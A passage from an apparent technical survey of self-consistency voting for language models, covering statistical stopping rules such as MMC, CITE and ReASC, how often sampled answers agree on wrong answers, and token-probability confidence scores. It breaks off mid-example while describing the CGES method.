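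MMC has two weaknesses. Its proof covers only runs in which the named leader is really behind at every round, not runs where the lead passes between the true favourite and another answer. The other weakness matters more in practice and comes from the second bet, which compares the leader with all the other answers combined. Suppose a model gives one answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over dozens of answers with 2% or less each. The 30% answer is easily the most common, but MMC will almost never certify it because the others combined outweigh it.

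Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, avoid both problems. The developer fixes a target answer before sampling starts, for example from a separate trial run, and CITE tests only whether the target is more common than every other individual answer. On open-ended questions, a strong rival may not have appeared yet, so CITE divides the permitted error into three equal parts:

- The first part covers a bet on the target against its most frequent rival so far. It has to reach $3/ε, or $60 at the 5% level.
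- The second covers a lower limit on the target's share.
- The third covers an upper limit on the share of any answer that has not appeared. After t responses, this is the smallest u for which (1 − u)^t / u is at most ε/3. At the 5% level it is 24% after 20 responses and 12% after 50.

CITE stops when the bet has reached its goal and the target's lower limit is above the limit for unseen answers. The guarantee again requires independent responses. The number of responses needed grows with 1/gap² and with the inverse of the target's share, but not with the number of possible answers. In a simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the target within 512 responses in 93% of runs, with an average of about 234. MMC certified it in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 responses. If the target isn't the most likely answer, CITE will usually never stop, so a developer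 also needs to set a maximum number of responses and decide what to do when it is reached.

### What the rules cost and save

A stronger guarantee requires more samples, even when a model gives the same answer every time. The table assumes 95% confidence. CITE's figure is its average for Qwen3-30B on ER-REASON, an emergency-room test on which that model's answers were highly concentrated.

| Rule | Identical responses before stopping | What a stop establishes |
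|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule | as few as 1 | The most likely answer, in 95% of cases averaged over questions like the past ones |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 4 | The same average, if there are two answers and every split is equally common |
| Window of five | 5 | Agreement in one batch, with no error rate for the whole run |
| MMC | 8 | The most likely answer, with at most 5% error on each question |
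| CITE | about 12 | The same, for an answer named in advance |
| Curtailment at 40 | 21 | The same result as the full vote |

On easy questions the differences are small in absolute terms. Huang, Ma and Zhou compared Adaptive-Consistency with their own rule on CommonsenseQA, drawing at random from 40 stored responses per question. The results below use the realistic version of their rule, which learns its prior from other questions.

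| Model | Target confidence | Adaptive-Consistency: responses | Adaptive-Consistency: accuracy | Bayesian rule: responses | Bayesian rule: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 95% | 5.3 | 87.2% | 1.0 | 86.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99% | 8.0 | 87.6% | 6.2 | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 5.1 | 86.0% | 1.0 | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 7.6 | 86.0% | 5.1 | 85.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 95% | 7.6 | 90.4% | 4.6 | 88.6% |
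| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 99% | 12.0 | 90.0% | 9.1 | 89.3% |

Adaptive-Consistency gets close to its minimum of four responses here. The Bayesian rule uses two to four fewer, sometimes with lower accuracy. For the first two models at 95% confidence, it saves responses by not voting at all, and accuracy falls by less than a point, which mostly shows that voting helped little on this test.

Stopping rules no longer save samples when the model's top two answers are almost equally likely. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang and colleagues tested a version of CITE for four known answers alongside PPR-1v1, an older anytime-valid test that compares the leading answer with each rival separately. They used 90 multiple-choice questions and narrowed the gap between the top two answers by raising the sampling temperature for the final answer. As the typical gap fell from 61 points to 10, the number of responses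 needed per question rose from 46 to 1,733 for PPR-1v1 and from 58 to 1,712 for CITE. The extra responses established which answer the model slightly preferred, but accuracy stayed at about 71%.

At the normal temperature and with a limit of 128 responses, PPR-1v1 correctly certified the most likely answer in 89% of runs with Qwen3-1.7B but only 36% with Llama-3.2-1B. (The paper's own method cuts these costs by using the probabilities of all the candidate answers, which puts it outside the count-based rules.)

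MMC's savings on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were modest too. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a permitted error of 10%, it used an average of 39.3 responses per question when the limit was 50, and 74.9 when the limit was 100. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the full vote. The average nearly doubled when the limit doubled, so many questions probably reached the limit without a certificate. Raising the permitted error to 40% only reduced the average from 74.9 responses to 73.1.

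A rule that reaches its sample limit usually returns the most common answer anyway. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of refusing when the remaining budget looks too small to identify the most likely answer. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, the method used 22.3% fewer responses than always sampling eight, and it declined 18.8% of the questions. It's hard to call all of that reduction a saving, because the declined questions still have to be answered some other way. These figures come from a "practical" mode with no proven error rate; the mode that has one could not reach its threshold within the 16 responses available per question.

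Other methods divide a budget of responses across a batch of questions instead of deciding when to stop on each one separately. *PETS* uses a warm-up stage to estimate how many responses different questions need. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Feng, Alonso and colleagues, describes Blend-ASC, which also allocates responses dynamically. Such methods suit offline jobs better than a live service, where questions arrive one at a time.

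### What a certificate covers

The error rates of MMC and CITE depend on the responses being independent. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe explain that separate requests with the same prompt meet this condition. Responses that branch from the same opening reasoning are not independent. Sampling more branches shows what the model tends to conclude from that opening, but a different opening might have led to a different conclusion.

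A certificate also applies only to its own question. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems, picked a candidate answer for each from a trial run and tested whether it had a majority. On average, the candidate made up about 42% of the model's responses to a problem, yet the test certified a majority on 24% of the problems. Each of those certificates can be valid, because the model was consistent on some problems and scattered on others. But they would be misleading as evidence of the model's consistency on AIME in general.

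Even a valid certificate concerns only the model's most likely answer, which can be wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states the condition under which voting does lead to the truth. If the correct answer is the most likely one, with a lead of Δ over the next, and there are at most m possible answers, a vote among b responses is wrong with probability at most

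(m − 1) × exp(−bΔ²/2).

If a model is 40 percentage points more likely to give one of two answers than the other, the less likely answer has at most a 4% chance of winning a vote among 40 responses. This limit also applies when the less likely answer is the right one.

The accuracy of the model's most likely answer limits what better stopping can achieve. On CommonsenseQA, Huang, Ma and Zhou found that the most likely answer was correct 87.6% of the time, while the correct answer was among the top two in 93.3% of cases. A rule that always found the most likely answer would score 87.6%, however many responses it drew.

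## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

The model's most likely answer was wrong on about one in eight CommonsenseQA questions, and on harder tests the share can exceed half. The samples often agree on these wrong answers, so there is no low agreement to warn of the error. *Wrong consensus* is strong agreement among samples on an incorrect answer, and an agreement gate accepts it just as it accepts strong agreement on a correct one.

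### How often strong agreement is wrong

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) audited 265,000 responses that 53 students had collected for a graduate computer science course. The students drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1 from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which offers four options, and from AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Two or three students typically covered the same question with the same model, so Ding could check whether an error recurred.

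Ding measured the rank correlation between how much the samples agreed and whether their most common answer was right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but it was as low as 0.20 and no higher than 0.59. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Average agreement | Plurality answers right | Correlation | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
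|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement but was no more accurate than the mini version. Accepting an answer only when at least 80% of the model's responses agreed would keep three quarters of the answers and lower the error rate from 52% to just 48%. For the mini model with step-by-step reasoning, the same rule would lower the error rate from 42% to 28%.

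Repeating the experiment would not have exposed many of these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement among the responses, but at most 30% of them were correct.

The data have several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the mini model (89% against 82%) but the same accuracy (48%). Some GPQA questions also seem to have wrong answer keys, which would inflate the error rate. The students never prompted the full GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, which might have helped it as it helped the mini model. The 48% figure therefore applies to a 2025 model answering without prompted reasoning, and current reasoning models may do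 much better.

Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models, with ten responses to each of the same 48 questions. When at least 80% of a model's responses agreed, the shared answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus reached that level of agreement on 88% of the questions, but its plurality answers were right on only 58%, compared with 63% for Sonnet. That gap is two or three questions, which is weak evidence about which model is more accurate. The check suggests that a larger model's responses can agree more often without being more accurate.

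### When voting lowers accuracy

Bahuguna found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, another small model. Yet going from one response to a vote among 64 raised average accuracy slightly for both, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. In an invented example with ten questions, the model answers six hard ones correctly 20% of the time and gives a particular wrong answer more often. It answers the four easier ones correctly 60% of the time, so a single response is right 36% of the time on average. Choosing the most common answer from a large number of samples gets the hard questions wrong and the easier ones right, for a score of 40%. Voting lowers accuracy by 20 points on each hard question and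 raises it by 40 points on each easier one.

Once all 64 responses are in, the vote is either right or wrong, so it lowers accuracy on every question where it is wrong and at least one response was right. Bahuguna's percentages are therefore close to the vote's own error rates, 63% and 69%, minus the questions that the model never got right. They mean that these models' most common answer is usually wrong on this test, but not that a single response would be the better choice overall.

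Bahuguna's test of an agreement gate is more useful to a developer. The gate draws eight responses and accepts the plurality answer if at least six agree. Otherwise it takes a vote among 64. It used an average of 40.4 responses per question for Qwen and 45.6 for Llama, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always drawing 64. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better than the fixed vote. The gate had little room to improve accuracy, because the full vote will usually return the same answer when six of eight responses agree.

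Agreement was also a poor guide to which answers were right. Qwen's plurality answer was correct on 52.5% of the questions with at least 75% agreement, 27.7% of those with 50–75%, and 33.9% of those below 50%. For Llama the figures were 28.6%, 33.3% and 30.4%. Llama's single responses were barely more accurate than random guessing among four options, so agreement could reflect little knowledge. Bahuguna did not find the mechanism behind the gate's failure.

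### Errors that every sample repeats

A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They found that such errors remain as common or become more common as models grow, and that four error-detection methods all detected them poorly. A detector that uses a second model did better.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that semantic entropy, computed from 15 samples per question, had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors where the samples varied and 0.46, below chance, on self-consistent errors. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, because an answer that every sample repeats has zero entropy, the most confident score possible. A right answer can at best tie with such an error, so the AUROC can't rise above 0.5. How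 much this matters in practice depends on how many errors are self-consistent.

They can be common even when the answer is an open-ended number. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters questions about company filings from a test called FinQA, and compared each model's first answer with eight more. When all eight matched the first, the answer was still wrong 15–23% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B was unanimous on 82% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on only 36%, so a gate that required unanimity would accept very different numbers of answers. (Wang estimates that the grading itself is wrong on 4–6% of answers, which may account for some of these apparent errors.)

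More capable models make fewer errors, but voting often can't fix the ones that remain. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with five responses to each, and concludes that frontier models' errors are hard to correct by resampling. The GPT-5 results support this only in part. Voting raised its accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of the about 28 questions that the first response got wrong. When the leading models still missed a question after voting, they had typically given the same wrong answer all five times. Small models were unanimous on only 35–45% of questions and gained 3.9–4.9 points from voting.

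*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on altered versions of each question instead of repeating the same question. The alterations included paraphrases, translations and added irrelevant text. According to Bahuguna's summary, the questions were about finance and the models answered about nine in ten correctly. Of their errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1.

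That figure means that 60% of errors are consistent, not that 60% of consistent answers are errors. Among 100 such questions, about ten answers would be wrong, and six of those would be consistent. A gate that accepted consistent answers would therefore let through six of the ten errors. More than nine in ten of the answers it accepted could still be correct, because most of the 90 correct answers would pass too.

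### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models differ from other models in their training data and methods, so comparing one with another model can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights, the numbers learned in training. He tested an 8-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter version in both modes, along with four other models. Each of these eight configurations generated eight responses to each of 1,171 questions from five tests, or 74,944 responses in total.

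For each question, Althoubi calculated a *collision index*, which is the probability that two wrong responses picked at random give the same answer. If n responses are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 18. Two of the eight responses give 18, four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. There are six wrong responses, so the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 12/30, or 0.4. The vote returns 12. If the six wrong responses had given six different answers, the index would have been 0 and the right answer would have won with just two votes.

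The table shows the average collision index with reasoning off and on. The last two columns give the share of questions on which fewer than half of the responses were right.

| Test | Model size | Collision, off | Collision, on | Under half right, off | Under half right, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
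| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two sets of weights and both models answered the same questions. Taken individually, four of the ten increases are also uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

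The averages also cover different questions, because the index can be computed only for questions with at least two wrong responses, and a reasoning model makes fewer errors. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 such questions with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions where both modes gave at least two wrong responses. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

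On its own, this would make voting less effective, since wrong answers are more likely to outvote the right one when they coincide. But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions with fewer than half the responses right from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. Only on these questions does it matter much whether the wrong answers coincide, because a right answer with most of the votes wins anyway. (Althoubi's count includes questions with no right response at all, which no vote can rescue.)

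The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, a vote among eight responses removed about a quarter of single-response errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, and weighting the votes by various confidence signals did not significantly improve on a plain vote. With reasoning, a gate therefore has fewer wrong answers to catch, but the samples are more likely to agree on those that remain. Agreement ranked Qwen3's answers slightly better with reasoning off. Its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.95 with reasoning off and 0.92 with it on for the 8B model, and 0.96 and 0.94 for the 32B model.

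### Why wrong answers agree

Responses can agree on a wrong answer because the model consistently gives that answer a high probability, so separate responses reach it independently. They can also agree because the responses in a batch share something else, such as a prompt that steers them all toward the same answer.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used a simulation to estimate how much of the agreement on wrong answers a model's stable preferences could explain. For each batch of responses whose most common answer was wrong, they estimated the model's preferences from other batches on the same question. They then simulated independent responses with those preferences and kept the simulated votes that came out wrong. If agreement averaged 70% in the simulated votes and 90% in the real ones, for example, stable preferences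 would reproduce 78% of the real agreement.

For the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data, stable preferences reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues then collected new responses from five open-weight models on both tests, and stable preferences reproduced essentially all of the agreement for every model on each test.

The difference between the models may come from how people collected the responses, so GPT-4.1's errors need not have an additional source. Ding's batches came from students with different prompts, while Zhang and colleagues used one fixed procedure. When the simulated preferences varied from batch to batch, the simulation more than reproduced the remaining agreement on AIME.

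A model may consistently favor one answer in one batch of samples and a different answer in the next. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of batches that the students had collected from GPT-4.1 mini under nominally the same conditions. The most common answer differed between the two batches on 40% of GPQA questions. Even where agreement was at least 98%, it differed on 17%. Differences between the students' prompts are one possible cause.

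*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) found that training can change what agreement among samples means. In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution. The copy can be certain of a step that the model cannot infer from the question, and standard training pushes the model towards that step anyway. The paper's method, GeoSD, gives such steps less weight and limits how far the model's predictions can shift.

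With Qwen3-8B, both methods raised accuracy on problems like those used in training from 61% to more than 82%. On four other maths tests, standard training lowered average accuracy from 51.9% to 43.8%, while GeoSD raised it to 60.5%. Jukić and Titov drew 16 responses to each problem in these four tests and compared agreement with accuracy. As agreement rose from just above 60% towards unanimity, the accuracy of the plurality answer rose from 60% to 89% after GeoSD but fell from 53% to 43% after standard training. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore recheck the agreement threshold, even if the questions and the prompt stay the same.

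### Shuffling the options

On multiple-choice questions, some agreement comes from an option's position rather than its content. A model that always picked B would have 100% agreement on every question, whatever the correct answer was. Ding tested for this on 48 GPQA questions, with 50 responses for the original option order and 50 for each of two random orders.

The plurality answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever its content, although D was the correct answer to a quarter of the questions in the original order. Shuffling also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, but these drops are uncertain because there were so few questions.

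A developer can put the options in a different order for each response and count votes by the content of the chosen option instead of its letter. The model that always picks B would then spread its votes evenly over the four options, and the low agreement would prompt more sampling. Ding did not test this kind of vote, so the experiment shows that shuffling can expose agreement caused by position, but it doesn't show that shuffling improves the final answer.

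Order can matter in other tasks too. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (Byerly, 2024) reports that repeated sampling amplifies positional errors when a model works with long texts.

Shuffling won't remove an error that comes from a misunderstanding of the subject. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, most errors survived paraphrasing, translation and other changes to the question. Positional bias can't explain Althoubi's multiple-choice results, because the weights and the options were the same with reasoning on and off.

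### Combining prose and programs

A bigger change is to have the model solve the problem in two ways. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) alternates between responses that reason in prose and ones that write a program, which the software runs to get the answer. A prose solution may contain an arithmetic slip that a program would avoid, while a program may use the wrong operation. These mistakes are unlikely to produce the same wrong number.

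In the fastest version, sampling stops as soon as any prose answer matches any program answer. If no match appears, the Adaptive-Consistency rule can still stop it, and otherwise it ends at 40 responses. Saparkhan and colleagues tested this on five sets of mathematical, financial and table-based questions with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Average responses | Average accuracy |
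|---|---|---|
| Vote among 40 prose responses | 40 | 84.6% |
| Adaptive-Consistency, prose only | 7.2 | 84.6% |
| Stop at the first match between prose and program | 4.3 | 85.4% |
| Vote among 20 prose and 20 program responses, combined | 40 | 85.6% |

On average, 78.6% of questions needed only two responses. Stopping when a prose response and a program agreed was more accurate than stopping when two prose responses or two programs agreed.

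The paper also estimates that a matching answer is "safe" more than 99% of the time, where "safe" means that the answer is right or that the full set of responses would also have produced a wrong answer. On the MATH problems, the combined vote was wrong on about a quarter of questions, and stopping early on any of those counts as safe. The estimate is therefore evidence that more sampling would rarely help, but it doesn't show that the matching answer is nearly always right.

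When the prose solution and the program gave the same wrong answer, they usually shared a misreading of the question, and the program correctly executed the wrong calculation. In some cases, both treated a recurring pay rise as a single one, or counted the year a company broke even as its first profitable year.

The method also depends on the model's ability to write programs. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given extra training in both formats, stopping at the first match gave 49.8% accuracy on MATH, compared with 51.4% for a full prose vote. A more cautious version, which used past data to decide how much weight to give a match, reached 51.6%. The method only suits questions whose answers a program can compute.

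Asking a different company's model can help, but its errors may not be independent either. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Haiku, 10 of 14 for Sonnet and 6 of 12 for Opus. Chance would produce a match about a third of the time, given how often each model chose each letter. The excess was statistically clear for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models got six questions wrong, though the answer keys for some of those may be faulty.

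### Where agreement is useful

Agreement is most dependable for saving computation. In a simulation on the students' data, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed, which cut the average number of responses from 50 to 19.8 and left the share of wrong answers at 60.3%. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the saving was 82%.

Using agreement to choose a model worked less well. Ding simulated a system that sent questions with low agreement from the mini model to the full GPT-4.1. At best it reached 36% accuracy, slightly better than choosing questions at random (34%) but worse than using the mini model for everything (40%). The full GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the mini model in this data, so switching to it didn't help. A more accurate second model could change that result.

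Agreement predicts correctness best when it varies from question to question. If nearly every question reaches 90% agreement, a threshold does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the Claude models in Ding's check, agreement correlated with correctness at 0.74 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Opus, which had the highest average agreement, at 94%. These estimates come from only 48 questions, but the pattern also held for the GPT-4.1 models, where agreement predicted correctness better for the mini version than for the full one on both tests.

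Open-ended answers also help, because guesses rarely match. In Althoubi's results for Qwen3, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the open-ended problems of MATH-500, but only 0.74 to 0.77 on the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond.

Lucky guesses account for part of that gap. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, then K = (a − c)/(1 − c). No signal from the model's own output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

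K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond, where a random guess is right 25% of the time (c = 25%). By this formula, it answered only 18% of the questions without guessing, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC was therefore 0.735, and agreement between samples reached 0.605. On AIME, where a random guess is right one time in 1,000, the limit is close to 1.

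Even on open-ended questions, agreement can be a weak signal of correctness if the model can rarely solve the problem. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on only 17% of the AIME questions, and agreement correlated with correctness at just 0.31. The mini model was right on 24% of the same questions, with a correlation of 0.52.

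## Stopping on the token probabilities of each answer

Counting votes gives every response equal weight, so Adaptive-Consistency needs four matching responses before it stops, even on an easy question. A system can also score each response separately, using the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. It can then accept an answer after a single response, give some votes more weight, or abandon a response partway through. The scores add almost no computation, but a developer needs either a provider that returns token probabilities or a model running on their own hardware.

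### Scores computed from token probabilities

Let pₜ be the probability the model gave to the token it drew at position t of a trace with N tokens. The *mean log-probability* is

(1/N) Σ ln pₜ.

Dividing by N keeps long traces comparable with short ones. If every token has a probability of 99%, the probability of the whole trace is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The exponential of the mean log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1. An improbable token lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43 and the ordinary average is 0.63.

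*Self-certainty* measures how concentrated the model's whole prediction is at each position. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, define it as

cₜ = −(1/|V|) Σ ln Pₜ(w),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary V. Fu and colleagues use only the k most probable tokens, which is more practical when a provider returns only a few. With three tokens at 98%, 1% and 1%, the score is 3.08, and with 40%, 30% and 30% it is 1.11. The score is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the logarithms of the other probabilities are then large negative numbers. Unlike the mean log-probability, it doesn't depend on which token the software drew. If the software happens to pick one of the 1% tokens, self-certainty at that position is still 3.08.

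Averaging self-certainty over a whole trace can hide a weak stretch. Suppose a trace of 20,000 tokens scores 15 throughout, except for 2,048 consecutive tokens that score 8. The average is still 14.3. Fu and colleagues therefore average over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and derive three scores:

- *Lowest-group confidence* is the average in the weakest window, which is 8 in this example.
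- *Bottom-10% confidence* is the mean of the weakest tenth of the windows.
- *Tail confidence* is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

Confidence at the end of a trace was more informative than confidence at the beginning. When Fu and colleagues kept only the traces whose first tenth had the highest confidence, average accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.9%.

A long trace contains more windows, so its weakest window tends to score lower even if the reasoning is equally good. Lowest-group confidence may therefore partly measure length. Althoubi found that length alone, with shorter traces counted as more likely to be right, had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500, which a more elaborate score should at least beat.

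The *answer-token margin* looks only at the point where the model gives its final choice. On a multiple-choice question, it is

ln P(chosen letter) − ln P(most probable other letter).

A margin of 10 means that the model gave the chosen letter about 22,000 times the probability of its nearest rival.

### Accepting the first answer above a threshold

The simplest stopping rule draws responses one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, taking the score from a follow-up question instead of the trace itself. After each response, they asked the model "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)" and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score.

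They first trained the model to make this score more accurate, without using an answer key. For each training question, they sampled many responses and gave each answer a target equal to its share of the total "Yes" probability. Training reduced calibration error in all 18 combinations of model and test. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it fell from 13.7% to 3.8%. But AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, fell in five of the 18, and a threshold rule depends on that ranking. The targets also come largely from agreement, so when most responses agree on a wrong answer, the model is trained to be confident in it.

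With Llama-3.1-8B and an average of 16 responses per question, the stopping rule reached 83.6% on the MathQA test. Choosing the highest-scoring response gave 81.0%, as did a plain vote. Little of this gain came from training the model's scores, since the untrained model's scores gave 83.4% on the same responses. A vote weighted by the trained scores also reached 83.6%, and it matched the stopping rule in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on stopping at the first high score.

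Retrying until a response passes can make the threshold much less reliable. Suppose half the questions are easy, with each response having an 80% chance of being right, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. On both kinds, right answers pass the threshold 50% of the time and wrong ones pass 10% of the time.

| Responses allowed per question | Questions with an accepted answer | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
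| 1 | 26% | 78% |
| 4 | 63% | 70% |
| 16 | 92% | 56% |
| No limit | 100% | 52% |

Responses to easy questions pass 42% of the time, and 95% of those that pass are right. For hard questions, the figures are 11% and 9%. With one attempt per question, hard questions account for a fifth of the accepted answers. With up to sixteen attempts, they account for 46%, because nearly every hard question eventually gets a response that passes.

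Each failed attempt is further evidence that a question is hard. In this example, answers that pass the same threshold are right 78% of the time when accepted on the first attempt, 45% on the fifth and 10% on the sixteenth.

Retrying raises the share of all questions the system answers correctly from 21% with one attempt to 51% with up to sixteen. But a developer who checked the threshold on single responses would expect 78% of accepted answers to be right, and with retries only 56% are. The developer has to check the threshold on the whole procedure, including the retries.

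### Giving confident answers more weight

Kim and colleagues' method, ReASC, avoids this problem by applying the threshold only once. It accepts the first response if that response's bottom-10% confidence meets the threshold, and otherwise starts counting votes. The threshold is set using 128 labelled questions or, in a label-free version, a mixture model fitted to the scores. The table shows how the first-response check performed when the threshold was set with labelled questions.

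| Model | GSM8K: all first responses right | GSM8K: accepted | GSM8K: accepted accuracy | MATH-500: all first responses right | MATH-500: accepted | MATH-500: accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.1% | 49.0% | 91.3% | 41.4% | 7.2% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.4% | 51.2% | 97.8% | 63.2% | 34.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 59.6% | 97.6% | 71.2% | 38.4% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 95.6% | 60.6% | 98.6% | 77.6% | 36.6% | 97.3% |

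These results are good evidence that the score can pick out questions that need only one response. The benefit is smallest for a weak model on a hard test, where few responses pass.

When the first response fails the threshold, ReASC uses a weighted version of the Adaptive-Consistency rule. Each response adds

max(1, exp(0.7z))

to the count for its answer, where z is the number of standard deviations by which its confidence exceeds the average. A response with average or lower confidence adds 1, as in an ordinary vote. At z = 1 it adds 2.0, and at z = 2 it adds 4.1. The weighted counts then replace v₁ and v₂ in the Beta calculation, and sampling stops at 0.95 as before.

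Two matching responses with z = 1 give 0.969, so the rule stops after two responses instead of four. By this formula, a single response with z above 1.71 would be enough to stop. On one GSM8K question that Kim and colleagues worked through, the weighted rule stopped after four responses and the plain rule after seven.

In the plain rule, the 0.95 is the estimated probability that the leading answer is the one the model is more likely to give. The weighted figure doesn't estimate that probability, because a response with a weight of 4 is still only one draw from the model. It also doesn't estimate the probability that the answer is right, because the weights come from a formula chosen for its stable behaviour in tests.

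Kim and colleagues report that, for Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, ReASC used about 70% less computation than always sampling 16 responses, while Adaptive-Consistency alone saved 62.5%. Across five models, ReASC with a labelled threshold used 22–38% less computation than Adaptive-Consistency on GSM8K and 9–21% less on MATH-500, with accuracy within 0.8 points. Weighted counting without the first-response gate saved 7–15% on the two models tested, so the gate accounted for much of the remaining savings.

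### Computing a probability for each answer

ReASC still separates the confidence of a response from the probability calculation that decides when to stop. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, combine them by treating each response's confidence as the probability that its answer is right. If the response is wrong, the method assumes that every other candidate was equally likely to be the right answer. With K candidates, including one for answers that haven't appeared yet, candidate a gets the score

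s(a) = Π C × Π (1 − C)/(K − 1),

where C is a response's confidence. The first product covers the responses that gave a, and the second covers all the others. Dividing by the sum over all candidates turns the scores into probabilities. Sampling stops when one candidate passes a threshold, or when the budget runs out.

Suppose two responses give 12, each with confidence 0.5, and one gives 18 with confidence 0.9. With the "other" category, K is 3:

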